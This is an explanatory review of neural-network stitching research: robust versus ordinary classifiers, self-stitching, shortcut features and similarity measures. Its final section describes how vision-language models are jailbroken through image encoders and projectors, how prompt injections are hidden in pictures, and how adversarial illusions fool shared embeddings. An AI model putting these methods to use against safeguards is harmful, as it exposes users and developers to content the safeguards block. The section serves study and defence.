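Bansal and colleagues' stitching penalty depends on the choice of loss, and the early stitching studies all measured some form of accuracy on ordinary test images. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, also measured robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack. They had two reasons to expect robust and ordinary networks to be incompatible. Robust networks, which are trained to resist attacks, seem to rely on different features of an image from ordinary networks. Researchers can also reconstruct a recognisable picture from a robust network's internal vectors, but generally not from an ordinary network's.

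### Four networks and two objectives

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an image classifier whose layers form eight blocks. Two of the four networks had ordinary training. The other two came from other research groups, which had made them robust through elaborate versions of adversarial training. The basic version alters the training images at every step to make the network misclassify them, and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly.

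| Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 1 | 84.59% | 56.66% |
| Robust 2 | 80.24% | 52.07% |
| Ordinary 1 | 90.67% | 0% |
| Ordinary 2 | 93.66% | 0% |

The attacker may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. Balogh and Jelasity measured robust accuracy with a fast version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The fast version is slightly weaker than the full one and gave robust accuracies 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points higher on five robust networks, a small difference compared with the losses they found.

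They placed an affine stitch after each block in turn, always joining the two networks at the same depth, and ran every experiment three times. As before, the stitched network is F = A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B≤ℓ, where B is the source and A the target. Write θ for the numbers in the stitch s, which are the only weights that training adjusts. The plain objective is to find

min over θ of E[ L(F(x), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is a loss that grows as the network assigns the correct label a lower probability. E denotes the average over the training images. The adversarial objective adds a second term:

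min over θ of E[ (1 − α) L(F(x), y) + α max over δ of L(F(x + δ), y) ].

The perturbation δ has one entry for each colour value in the image, and no entry may exceed 8/255 in size. The maximum corresponds to the most damaging perturbation, in practice the worst one an attack finds during training. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the altered images. Balogh and Jelasity tried α = 1, which uses only altered images, and α = 0.5, which gives altered and unaltered images equal weight. With α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain objective.

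### Stitches fitted for accuracy

With the plain objective, stitching preserved accuracy at every block and for every combination of networks that Balogh and Jelasity tried. When one network was robust and the other ordinary, the stitched network's accuracy lay between theirs. When both were robust, it could exceed both.

Robust accuracy behaved differently and depended on the source network and the position of the stitch. With an ordinary source and a robust target, robustness was gone when the stitch came after the first few blocks, even though the remaining layers had all been adversarially trained as part of the target. According to earlier work that Balogh and Jelasity cite, altered and unaltered images still have similar vectors in the early layers of an ordinary network, and an attack takes effect deeper in the network. A possible explanation is therefore that by the middle blocks,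 the source is already passing on the vector of a wrong class.

When a robust source was stitched to an ordinary target, robustness survived only if the stitch was close to the output. That is perhaps unsurprising, since with an early stitch most of the layers come from the target, which never had adversarial training. Two robust networks stitched together showed a similar pattern. A stitch in the first half destroyed their robustness, even though every layer on either side of it came from a robust network.

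### The self-stitching control

Stitching two robust networks together might have reduced robustness because their representations did not match. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity inserted an affine stitch into a single robust network and fitted it for accuracy. The source and target are then the same network, so their representations match. The identity map, which leaves every vector unchanged, would have preserved both accuracy and robust accuracy exactly.

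Training did not converge to the identity map. At almost every block, the stitched network was more accurate than the original, but its robustness could fall considerably. The curves were similar to those for two different robust networks. Starting training from the identity instead of random numbers made little difference.

In a standard ResNet-18, which has some 11 million parameters, a stitch has only about 4,000 if placed after the first block and about 260,000 if placed after the last. The rest of the network was frozen, except that its normalisation layers could still update their averages of the data, but preliminary tests with those averages fixed gave practically the same performance.

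An invented example shows how a linear map can raise accuracy while lowering robustness. Suppose a robust network represents an image by two numbers (h₁, h₂), and its later layers answer "cat" if h₁ is positive and ignore h₂. An attacker can shift h₁ by at most 0.1 and h₂ by at most 1. One cat image has the vector (−0.2, 0.5), which the network gets wrong. Another has (0.5, 0.5), which it gets right even under attack, because h₁ stays at or above 0.4. Now insert a linear stitch that adds h₂ to h₁. The first image's h₁ becomes 0.3, so the network gets it right. The second image's h₁ rises to 1.0, but an attacker can now lower it by 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, to −0.1, so the network gets that image wrong under attack.

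The plain objective rewards this exchange because it has no term for altered images. Robust networks also have room to gain accuracy, since they classify fewer ordinary images correctly than the two ordinary networks do. Another possible cause is that the stitch produces vectors unlike those the target network computes itself, which adversarial training would not have prepared the target for. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that stitches fitted to a task loss tend to produce such vectors.

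### Stitches fitted adversarially

If the objective causes the loss of robustness, a stitch fitted with the adversarial objective should keep more of it, and it did between robust networks. The table summarises how robust accuracy changed in each combination.

| Source | Target | Stitch near the input | Stitch near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Kept | Kept |
| Ordinary | Robust | Partly kept | Lost |
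| Robust | Ordinary | Lost | Kept |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | None to keep | None to keep |

For two robust networks, α = 1 and α = 0.5 gave nearly identical results. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the altered images dominate the training in both cases because they produce larger losses. When they repeated the self-stitching test with the adversarial objective, a slight shift from robustness to accuracy remained. They point out that the two robust networks owe their performance to more sophisticated methods than the one used to train the stitch, so training the stitch may undo some of the benefit of those methods.

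Stitching two ordinary networks together did not produce a robust one. With α = 1, the stitched network assigned most images to a single class, so its ordinary accuracy was very low. Its robust accuracy was still above zero, because an attacker cannot change an answer that is always the same, and that answer is correct for one in ten CIFAR-10 images. A robust accuracy of around 10% in these experiments can therefore mean that the network has stopped distinguishing between images. With α = 0.5, stitches near the output recovered ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed close to zero.

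When the source was an ordinary network and the target a robust one, a stitch after the first blocks recovered some robustness without this collapse. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the first layers of an ordinary network preserve some of the features that a robust network uses. From the middle onwards those features seem to be gone, so adversarial fitting can't restore them, and the results resemble those for two ordinary networks.

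The remaining combination, a robust source with an ordinary target, failed when the networks were stitched near the input. With α = 1 the stitched network collapsed to predicting one class, and with α = 0.5 it recovered only part of its ordinary accuracy. However, the last few blocks of the ordinary network were a good replacement for those of the robust one.

### A conjecture about clustering

Balogh and Jelasity speculate that late layers are so easy to exchange because the vectors of images from the same class cluster together near a classifier's output. Two-dimensional plots of the vectors in blocks 4 to 8 show this clustering in both robust and non-robust networks. A late stitch may therefore need to do little more than map each of ten clusters to the corresponding cluster in the target.

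An affine map can do this easily. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, ten cluster centres will normally be in general position (none of them can be written as a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), so an affine map can send them to any ten points. This account would also explain why robustness comes from the source. The stitch would send an altered image to the target cluster that matches the source cluster it landed in, whether or not the source had put it in the right one.

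To test the idea, Balogh and Jelasity stitched together networks trained on different tasks. Some classified CIFAR-10 photographs and others classified digits in SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes, but their images have little in common. When they fitted the stitch on images from the source network's task, the last few layers of the other network could replace the source's own and preserve accuracy on that task. This worked better when the source was robust.

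They also tried to reconstruct images from stitched networks by searching for an image that produces a given vector just before the output. The search succeeded for a network with six robust blocks followed by two ordinary ones, and the pictures were perhaps even better than those from the fully robust network. Detailed information about the image had evidently passed through the ordinary layers.

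Both results fit the conjecture, but they don't show that clustering is the cause. The test across tasks measured only ordinary accuracy, and none of the experiments changed how tightly the vectors cluster while holding everything else fixed.

### Do robust networks resemble each other?

A year earlier, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) had found in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. At first sight, this seems to conflict with two robust networks losing their robustness when joined.

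They designed their method to avoid a flaw in common similarity scores. In a blog post about the work, *a better index of similarity*, Jones describes one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Because ears and tails usually appear in the same pictures, the two networks seem similar on ordinary photographs. The method instead starts from a picture of something else, such as a toucan, and adjusts it until one network gives it the same vector as a cat. If that network detects only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear detector does not respond to it. Among nine architectures trained on ImageNet, similarity measured by CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on images inverted in this way. It rose again as the networks became more robust.

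*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) reports a compatible result on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures shared many invariances. Two networks share an invariance if inputs that have the same representation in one also have the same representation in the other.

These findings are consistent with the success of adversarially fitted stitches between robust networks. They do not conflict with the failure of stitches fitted for accuracy alone, because such a stitch can reduce robustness even between identical networks, as happened in the self-stitching control.

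The resemblance between robust networks has turned out to depend on the dataset, the similarity measure and the kind of image. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared up to seven architectures on three datasets, using four similarity measures. On ImageNet, similarity generally rose with robustness, as Jones and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure rose significantly when the networks processed ordinary images. With inverted images, the trend held on all three datasets.

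Even on ImageNet, robust networks predicted the same class for an image less often than ordinary ones did. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. In the most robust networks, they replaced that layer with a new linear one and trained it on the standard ImageNet images. The networks' predictions then matched more often, but the networks lost some robustness, as in the self-stitching control, where a linear layer was also fitted to a robust representation. Unlike in the control, accuracy fell too, so this was not a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

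### Larger models

Balogh and Jelasity tested small image classifiers, largely because adversarial fitting takes a lot of computing. They trained more than 3,000 stitches, which took about a year of computing on one graphics processor. A single set of adversarial stitches for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, took more than five days. They checked their findings on ResNet-50, two other relatives of ResNet-18 and three more datasets, with one run for each setting, and saw similar patterns with two exceptions. Wide residual networks kept more robustness than the others when a stitch fitted for accuracy joined robust halves. Networks for MNIST's handwritten digits also kept more when the source was robust, possibly because many attacks on those images alter the black background, which a robust network can easily learn to ignore.

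The networks in each pair also had the same architecture, and all were convolutional. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, studied the same question with transformers as well, including ViT-Base on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They suspected that standard stitching makes robust and ordinary networks look more alike than they are. For each training image, they started from random noise and generated a second image that the source network represents almost identically. They fitted the stitch on these generated images so that the stitched network would match the target's own responses to them. The stitch also works on real test images if the target responds to each generated image as it would to the original, which means that the two networks ignore the same differences. Otherwise, the stitch learns from misleading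 examples and does badly.

Under this stricter test, robust and ordinary networks were clearly less compatible than standard stitching had suggested. Pairs of robust networks agreed most, on every architecture. This supports Jones and colleagues but does not repeat the 2023 experiment, because Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how closely the stitched network's predictions matched the target's. On an altered image, a stitched network can agree with an ordinary target by giving the same wrong answer.

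Researchers have since stitched much larger vision models. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined general-purpose image encoders with 24 layers each, including DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Even accuracy depended on how the stitch was trained. A stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after the second layer reached 25.1% accuracy on a satellite-image task when trained directly on that task, and 51.7% when first trained to reproduce SigLIP2's final features. On their own, with only a linear classifier added, the two encoders scored 46.7% and 53.5%.

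Mai and colleagues also used self-stitching to test whether a stitched model's gains came only from the extra trainable layer. With a stitch after layer 22, SigLIP2 joined to DINOv2 scored 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for SigLIP2 stitched to itself and 69.9% for DINOv2 stitched to itself. The extra layer therefore did not account for the whole gain. These scores are for unaltered images and do not measure how the joined encoders would perform under attack.

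CLIP, the weakest encoder in Mai and colleagues' study, worked well as a target but poorly as a source. They suggest that a weak source discards information that a stronger target cannot recover. This closely parallels the robustness experiments, in which the later blocks of an ordinary network had no robust features left to pass on.

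## Stitches that succeed between models that share no information, 2022 to 2025

In *Model Stitching* (2023), first presented at a workshop in 2022, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found that a network's last layers could be a very good replacement for another network's early layers. They should be a poor replacement if a network discards detail from layer to layer, so the result raised doubts about what a successful stitch shows. By 2025, other researchers had built working stitched networks whose two halves had little in common beyond the number of classes.

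### Late layers in place of early ones

Bansal and colleagues had joined networks only at matching depths. Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of every source network to every block of every target network. When two blocks had grids of different sizes, the stitch also resized the grid. They expected each source block to fit one or two target blocks at about the same depth.

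Accuracy was close to 90% whenever the source block was at least as deep as the target block, relative to the length of each network. Vectors from the end of one network could enter another near its start, pass through almost all its layers and still produce the right label. Stitching from an early block to a much later one did not work. Untrained networks also gave low accuracy, except where the stitched network used only a few of their layers.

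Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The task requires only the class of an image, so late layers may contain all the information the stitch has to pass on. Alternatively, the stitch may produce vectors that are unlike the target's own but that the target's remaining layers still classify correctly. They called the second explanation the hacking hypothesis.

To test it, they fitted a second set of stitches by direct matching, to see how close a stitch could get to the target's own vectors. The stitches trained on the task usually ended up farther away, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted. They also stitched deeper layers back to the target's input, so that the stitch produced pictures. The pictures lost detail as the source layer got deeper but otherwise had no clear pattern, and neither check settled the question.

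*Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (2025) later succeeded in the direction that had failed, joining the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer, with ImageNet accuracy close to that of the original models. But its stitches were nonlinear, and they may have performed some of the computation of the layers they skipped.

### Colours in a digit classifier

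The small ResNets had learned the same task from the same photographs, but Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks that they knew relied on different information. (Smith and Marcu had made the argument more briefly in a 2024 workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*.) They put handwritten digits from MNIST on coloured backgrounds and trained ResNet-18 classifiers on four versions of the data.

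| Training set | Images | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digits, each with its own background colour | The digit, which the colour also gives away |
| Digit | Digits on random colours | The digit |
| Colour | Digits on random colours | The colour |
| Colour-only | Plain patches of colour | The colour |

Their first experiment used the Digit network as the target, and they fitted and tested the stitches on Correlated images, where colour and shape both reveal the answer. The Digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. Every source beat that score at every position. The Colour network, whose training had rewarded it for ignoring shape, reached 99.9% when stitched before the first residual block.

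This result could arise because the target uses the outline of the digit, which a network trained to classify colours may still pass on, especially in its early layers. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test without digits. They joined a source trained on plain patches of colour to a target trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, which was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and fitted and tested the stitch on colour patches alone. The joined network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every position, although the patches contained no shapes and the target's training images had contained no colours.

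Stitching worked even without a source network. Ten random vectors, one for each class, took its place, with noise added to each to make 6,000 samples per class. A stitch could transform these samples so that the Digit network classified them at least as accurately as real images.

Smith and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with 1,000 classes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also stitched together larger networks trained on different data. These included a bird-song classifier, which receives recordings as spectrograms (pictures of sound frequencies over time), and a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet's photographs in which local texture no longer reveals the class. The table gives accuracy in per cent for stitches at four of the six positions they tried.

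| Source | Target | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Bird song | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet | Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized | ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The bird-song result is weaker evidence than it may appear. The joined network beat the target's own score only with the stitch just before the final layer, where only a linear classifier remains of the bird-song network. Since the stitch is also linear, the 88.4% score mainly shows that a linear classifier can separate the ten kinds of photograph using the ImageNet network's features. Random clusters are a harder test, because stitching succeeded there with several of the target's nonlinear blocks still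 in use.

The same approach worked on autoencoders. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothes to a decoder trained on digits. In one version they paired classes arbitrarily, such as bags with zeros, and in another they paired individual items by their positions in the two spaces. Both versions turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits, and the second produced sharper ones. They judged these results by eye.

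### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering, as Balogh and Jelasity had done in 2023 for late stitches. Suppose a colour network places red patches near (3, 0) and green patches near (0, 3), and the later layers of a digit classifier output "0" if the first coordinate is larger and "1" if the second is. If the stitch is the identity map, the joined network outputs "0" for red and "1" for green. A stitch that swaps the two coordinates produces the opposite outputs equally well. Red and zero are unrelated, and only the labels used to fit the stitch determine which cluster maps to which digit.

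Smith and colleagues made a similar swap inside a single network. They stitched a greyscale digit classifier to itself and shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 0 counted as a 1. At later positions, the stitched network learned the new labels about as accurately as the original had learned the true ones. Accuracy was somewhat lower at earlier positions, perhaps because the classes are less clearly clustered there.

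They also varied the noise around the random clusters, using a digit classifier that was 98% accurate on its own task. When they raised the noise radius from 0.5 to 1.0, the stitched network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. Changing the overlap between clusters could thus make the stitching penalty negative, zero or positive without changing what the source and target had in common.

A result with an untrained source further supports this account. Colour patches remain perfectly separable after passing through a ResNet-18 with random weights, and Smith and colleagues found that this network also reached 100% when stitched to the greyscale digit classifier. Defenders of stitching can reply that Bansal and colleagues had used an untrained source as a control, and that the same control here would have shown that the perfect score was no evidence of shared learning. But a trained source can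 also pass this control without shared learning. In an experiment with a smaller network, a trained colour source sometimes succeeded where an untrained one failed.

A negative penalty is also an unreliable sign that one representation is better than another, which is how Bansal and colleagues had interpreted it. On Correlated images, the colour-only source raised the Digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the Digit source raised the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that interpretation, each representation would be better than the other.

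Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, state in general terms what a stitch can measure. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the source's and target's representations and Y the label. They consider the condition

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0,

which means that Z₂ adds no information about the label to what Z₁ already provides. If the rest of the target makes the best possible use of Z₂ and the stitch may be any function, then a perfect stitch exists exactly when this condition holds. For a limited family of stitches, the corresponding quantity is the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues, with cross-entropy as the loss and negative values set to zero.

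In the Correlated images, the colour determines the label Y, and so does the shape. A representation of either therefore contains all the information about Y, so the theorem predicts a perfect stitch in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two representations with the same information about a detailed label have the same information about any coarser one, but not the reverse. For example, equal information about the breed of a dog guarantees equal information about whether the animal is a dog. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input, which an encoder for clothes joined to a decoder for digits does not do, even if the digits look good.

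### Task-loss against direct matching

Labels affect these results so much because the stitches were free to use them. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity asked whether direct matching, which does not use labels, would be a safer way to compare representations. A stitch can satisfy task-loss matching with any vector that leads to the right label, but to fully satisfy direct matching it must produce the vector that the target computes for the same input.

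Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. They checked whether each method could pick out the right layer. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network with the same architecture. The table shows the percentage of the time each method picked the right layer. Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets, which have 8 blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have 12.

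| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Every stitch started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test, so the later training must have caused the failure. No method did well between two transformers.

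To find out what that training did, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate network for each layer, called a detector, to distinguish the target's usual vectors from those it computes for unrelated images. They gave the detector vectors from the stitch and measured how well it separated them from the target's own, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. With task-loss matching, most results were close to 1, although the stitched network's accuracy was usually excellent. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, accuracy was high only where the detector could not tell the vectors apart.

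These measurements support the hacking hypothesis that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm. However, all the networks were fairly small image classifiers, and the experiments with detectors used only CIFAR-10.

In a further test, direct matching tracked function more closely than CKA. Balogh and Jelasity removed more and more directions from a layer's vectors and measured how much accuracy a simple classifier lost. On CIFAR-10 ResNets, the rank correlation between the lost accuracy and the change in similarity was 0.92 for direct matching, judged by accuracy, and 0.72 for CKA. They recommend using direct matching to measure similarity, and task-loss matching only as evidence that two representations are *not* compatible.

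Even that use needs care, because a stitch can fail when a good map exists but training does not find it. This happened when Mai and colleagues stitched large encoders at early layers using the task loss alone. Direct matching left errors of only about 0.001 at the stitch, but the target's remaining layers could amplify them into large differences in the final features. When they trained a stitch from SigLIP2 to DINOv2 after layer 2 on the task, it reached 35.8% accuracy starting from direct matching and 53.8% starting from a stitch that reproduced the target's final features.

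### Replies to the critics

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest tests depart from the method of Bansal and colleagues. With colour patches or random clusters, they fit the stitch on a task that the target never learned, which makes the rest of the target a fixed, complicated classifier for clusters that are not its own. The experiment on Correlated images is much closer to the original method, but its source may leak information about shape. A defender of stitching could therefore accept every result and still argue that the method works when both networks are trained on the same task and an untrained source serves as a control.

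Athanasiadis and colleagues accept the criticism and try to repair the method. In 2025 they proposed functional latent alignment, which asks the stitched network to reproduce the target's computation at every stage after the stitch. Let g_l(x) be the target's own vector at layer l and h_l(x) the stitched network's vector at the same layer. The stitch minimises the average of

Σ C_l ‖h_l(x) − g_l(x)‖ / ‖g_l(x)‖,

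where the sum runs from the stitch to the last layer before the classifier. The weights C_l add up to 1 and are equal by default. Direct matching corresponds to keeping only the first term, and so treats an error that later layers would ignore as seriously as one they would amplify. Matching the final features, as Mai and colleagues did, roughly corresponds to keeping only the last.

Functional latent alignment is a stricter criterion than the task loss, but by 2026 its inventors had found that it could also be misleading. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a small added square whose colour indicated the class. On photographs without the squares, this network did only slightly better than chance. They then stitched it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using photographs with squares. In the deeper layers, functional latent alignment indicated that the two networks were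 highly similar, as did every other objective they tried, including direct matching. Both networks had learned to sort the same photographs into the same classes, so a change of task cannot explain the result.

Fitting the stitch on generated images did separate the two networks. The source represents these images almost as it represents the photographs, and Athanasiadis and colleagues applied the same method to robust networks. If the source relies on coloured squares, the image generated for a cat need not contain anything like a cat. The target then gives no cat-like response for the stitch to reproduce, and similarity quickly fell to chance level. Functional latent alignment and matching the target's output probabilities both worked well with these images. Training on the correct labels did not, because it never uses the target's response.

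This repair failed on ViT-Base, a larger transformer, where matching output probabilities on the generated images did not recover the trivial stitch between a network and itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check any of these methods against.

### When the shortcut breaks

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not elsewhere, such as a background colour that happens to match the digit. A stitch that relies on a shortcut should fail when the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Smith and colleagues did not measure this, because the colours in their tests always matched the digits as they had during fitting.

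Athanasiadis and colleagues did measure it, for image classifiers. Their source network was trained on ten ImageNet classes and their target on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, both using photographs without coloured squares. They fitted the stitch on CIFAR-10 photographs with squares, then tested it twice, once with the squares matched to the same classes as during fitting and once with the squares reassigned to different classes. They compared how closely the stitched network's predictions agreed with the target's in the two tests.

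Agreement was lower with the reassigned squares for every objective. The gap was widest when each class had its own square position as well as its own colour, and it nearly vanished when random noise replaced the squares. With the generated images, the gap shrank greatly, often to almost zero, for every objective that uses the target's responses. A smaller gap also appeared between two networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the problem can occur without a change of task.

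Neither network was trained on the squares, so the joined network's dependence on them came from the stitch. An attacker might be able to change the joined network's answer by pasting a square into a photograph. This is an inference, because Athanasiadis and colleagues tested reassigned squares, not an attack. None of these studies tested whether shortcuts cause failures in deployed adapters or in translators between language models.

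The experiment suggests that engineers should repeat any test of a translator with suspected shortcuts removed or reassigned. Fitting without labels does not prevent the problem, since direct matching and functional latent alignment also exploited the squares. Broader calibration data may help, and does not necessarily reduce accuracy much. When Mai and colleagues fitted a stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 on 1.1 million general-purpose images, it reached 53.8% accuracy on satellite photographs, compared with 54.7% when fitted on satellite photographs. They did not test whether the broader data made the stitch less dependent on shortcuts.

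## Attacks that enter through adapters or cross between representation spaces, 2023 to 2025

Athanasiadis and colleagues exposed a weakness in stitched classifiers by moving coloured squares between photographs, though they did not intend this as an attack. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are also joined networks, and researchers have deliberately attacked them since at least 2023. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on another. The leading explanation for those failures implies that a good translator could make the attacks work across models.

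### How an image reaches a language model

A common type of vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model through an adapter called a projector. The encoder is often CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. If I(x) is the encoder's output for image x, W is the projector and H holds the vectors of the user's text, the language model f answers with

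Y = f([W·I(x), H]).

The brackets mean that the language model receives both sets of vectors in one sequence. A projector can be a single matrix or a small network. Developers usually freeze the encoder and train the projector, often together with the language model, on pictures paired with text.

The projector lets an attacker change the language model's input in small steps. Text reaches the model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own fixed vector. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't shift a token's vector slightly, so finding a harmful text means trying many substitutions. Pixel values are close to continuous, and every operation from the pixels to the answer is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can calculate how to change each pixel to make a chosen answer more likely. An image can also give the language model inputs that no text could, because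 the projector's output need not equal any token's vector.

### Attacks on the encoder alone

Most image attacks of the time required the weights of the whole chain. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) used only those of the image encoder, which developers often take from a public release. They split a harmful request into a vague, harmless question and a picture that supplied its subject. They made this picture by altering a harmless-looking one until its CLIP vector was close to that of the harmful content.

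This works because the rest of the system depends on the picture only through I(x). If two pictures have the same encoder output, W·I(x) is also the same for any W, so the language model gets the same input from both. An exact match would work against every model that uses the encoder, but in practice the match is approximate.

Shayegani and colleagues tested four kinds of target for the altered picture across eight categories of prohibited content. They sent 6,400 queries to two models, and three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. The table shows the average share of attempts that produced harmful output.

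| What the altered picture imitated | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| A text, as encoded by CLIP | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of the words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Text targets failed. CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of its space, although it is supposed to give matching pairs similar vectors. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image fitted to a text vector ends up far from where real images lie, so the model treats it as unfamiliar. They attribute the lower figures for LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its weaker understanding of images and warn against reading them as a sign of safety.

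They also hid indirect prompt injections in pictures. In 1,350 attempts with everyday requests, such as writing a cover letter, the hidden content entered the answer 75% to 81% of the time on LLaVA and 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, depending on the kind of target.

If the disguised picture's embedding exactly matched that of the openly harmful one, a model would answer both the same way. The disguise can get the picture past a person or a filter that inspects it, but it doesn't explain why the language model complies. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the compliance to safety training that covered only text. That training had not prepared the language model for a harmful subject that arrived through the projector.

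### Illusions in shared embeddings

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked encoders that place images, sounds and text in one space. In ImageBind, for example, a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking should have similar vectors. The researchers altered images slightly to move their vectors towards those of unrelated texts. Any system built on the embedding may then treat the image as showing what the text describes, even if the attacker knows nothing about that system.

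The attack altered 100 ImageNet photographs to match randomly chosen wrong labels. In ImageBind, the original photographs and their correct labels had an average cosine of 0.29. When no colour value could change by more than 1/255 of its range, the altered photographs had an average cosine of 0.57 with the wrong labels, and ImageBind assigned those labels to 93% of them. With a limit of 16/255, these figures rose to 0.96 and 100%. Correct matches are thus fairly loose in this space, and an attacker can produce false matches that are much closer.

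The illusions also worked on models that use the embedding. An image generator produced pictures from the altered photographs' vectors, and a separate classifier gave 64% of the pictures the attacker's label. With unaltered photographs, it gave only 42% of the generated pictures the correct label. PandaGPT, a language model connected to ImageBind, was tested on thermal images. A judging model rated its descriptions as unsafe for about two thirds of the altered images and none of the originals.

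How well the illusions transferred between encoders depended on how the encoders were related. The table shows how often illusions fitted on one encoder succeeded on another. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, available as a transformer and as a ResNet.

| Fitted on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
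| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | – | 90% | – |

ImageBind extends a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP extends a ResNet version, so illusions fitted on a single encoder transferred only between closely related models. Even then, they transferred only to the partly trained AudioCLIP shown in the table, not to the fully trained version. Illusions fitted on both OpenCLIP models at once worked on both families.

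Amazon's Titan embedding, whose internals are secret, was harder to attack. Only 3% of the illusions transferred to it directly. A search that repeatedly queried Titan succeeded 30% of the time on its own and 42% of the time when it started from the illusions.

Compressing images as JPEG files before encoding them cut the illusions' success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. But when Zhang and colleagues optimised the illusions to survive compression, the success rates were 88% and 94%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes regenerating each input several times with a generative model and combining the results, and reports attack success rates near zero on ImageBind. The JPEG result shows why such a defence has to be tested against attackers who know about it.

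### Jailbreak images that fail on other models

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other classifiers, and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether jailbreak images also transfer between vision-language models, using more than 40 open models with various encoders, language models and training data. They optimized each image to make a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

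The images always worked on the model they were fitted on but had little or no effect on other models, even ones that shared its image encoder or language model. Fitting an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as fitting it on one, and the image then worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

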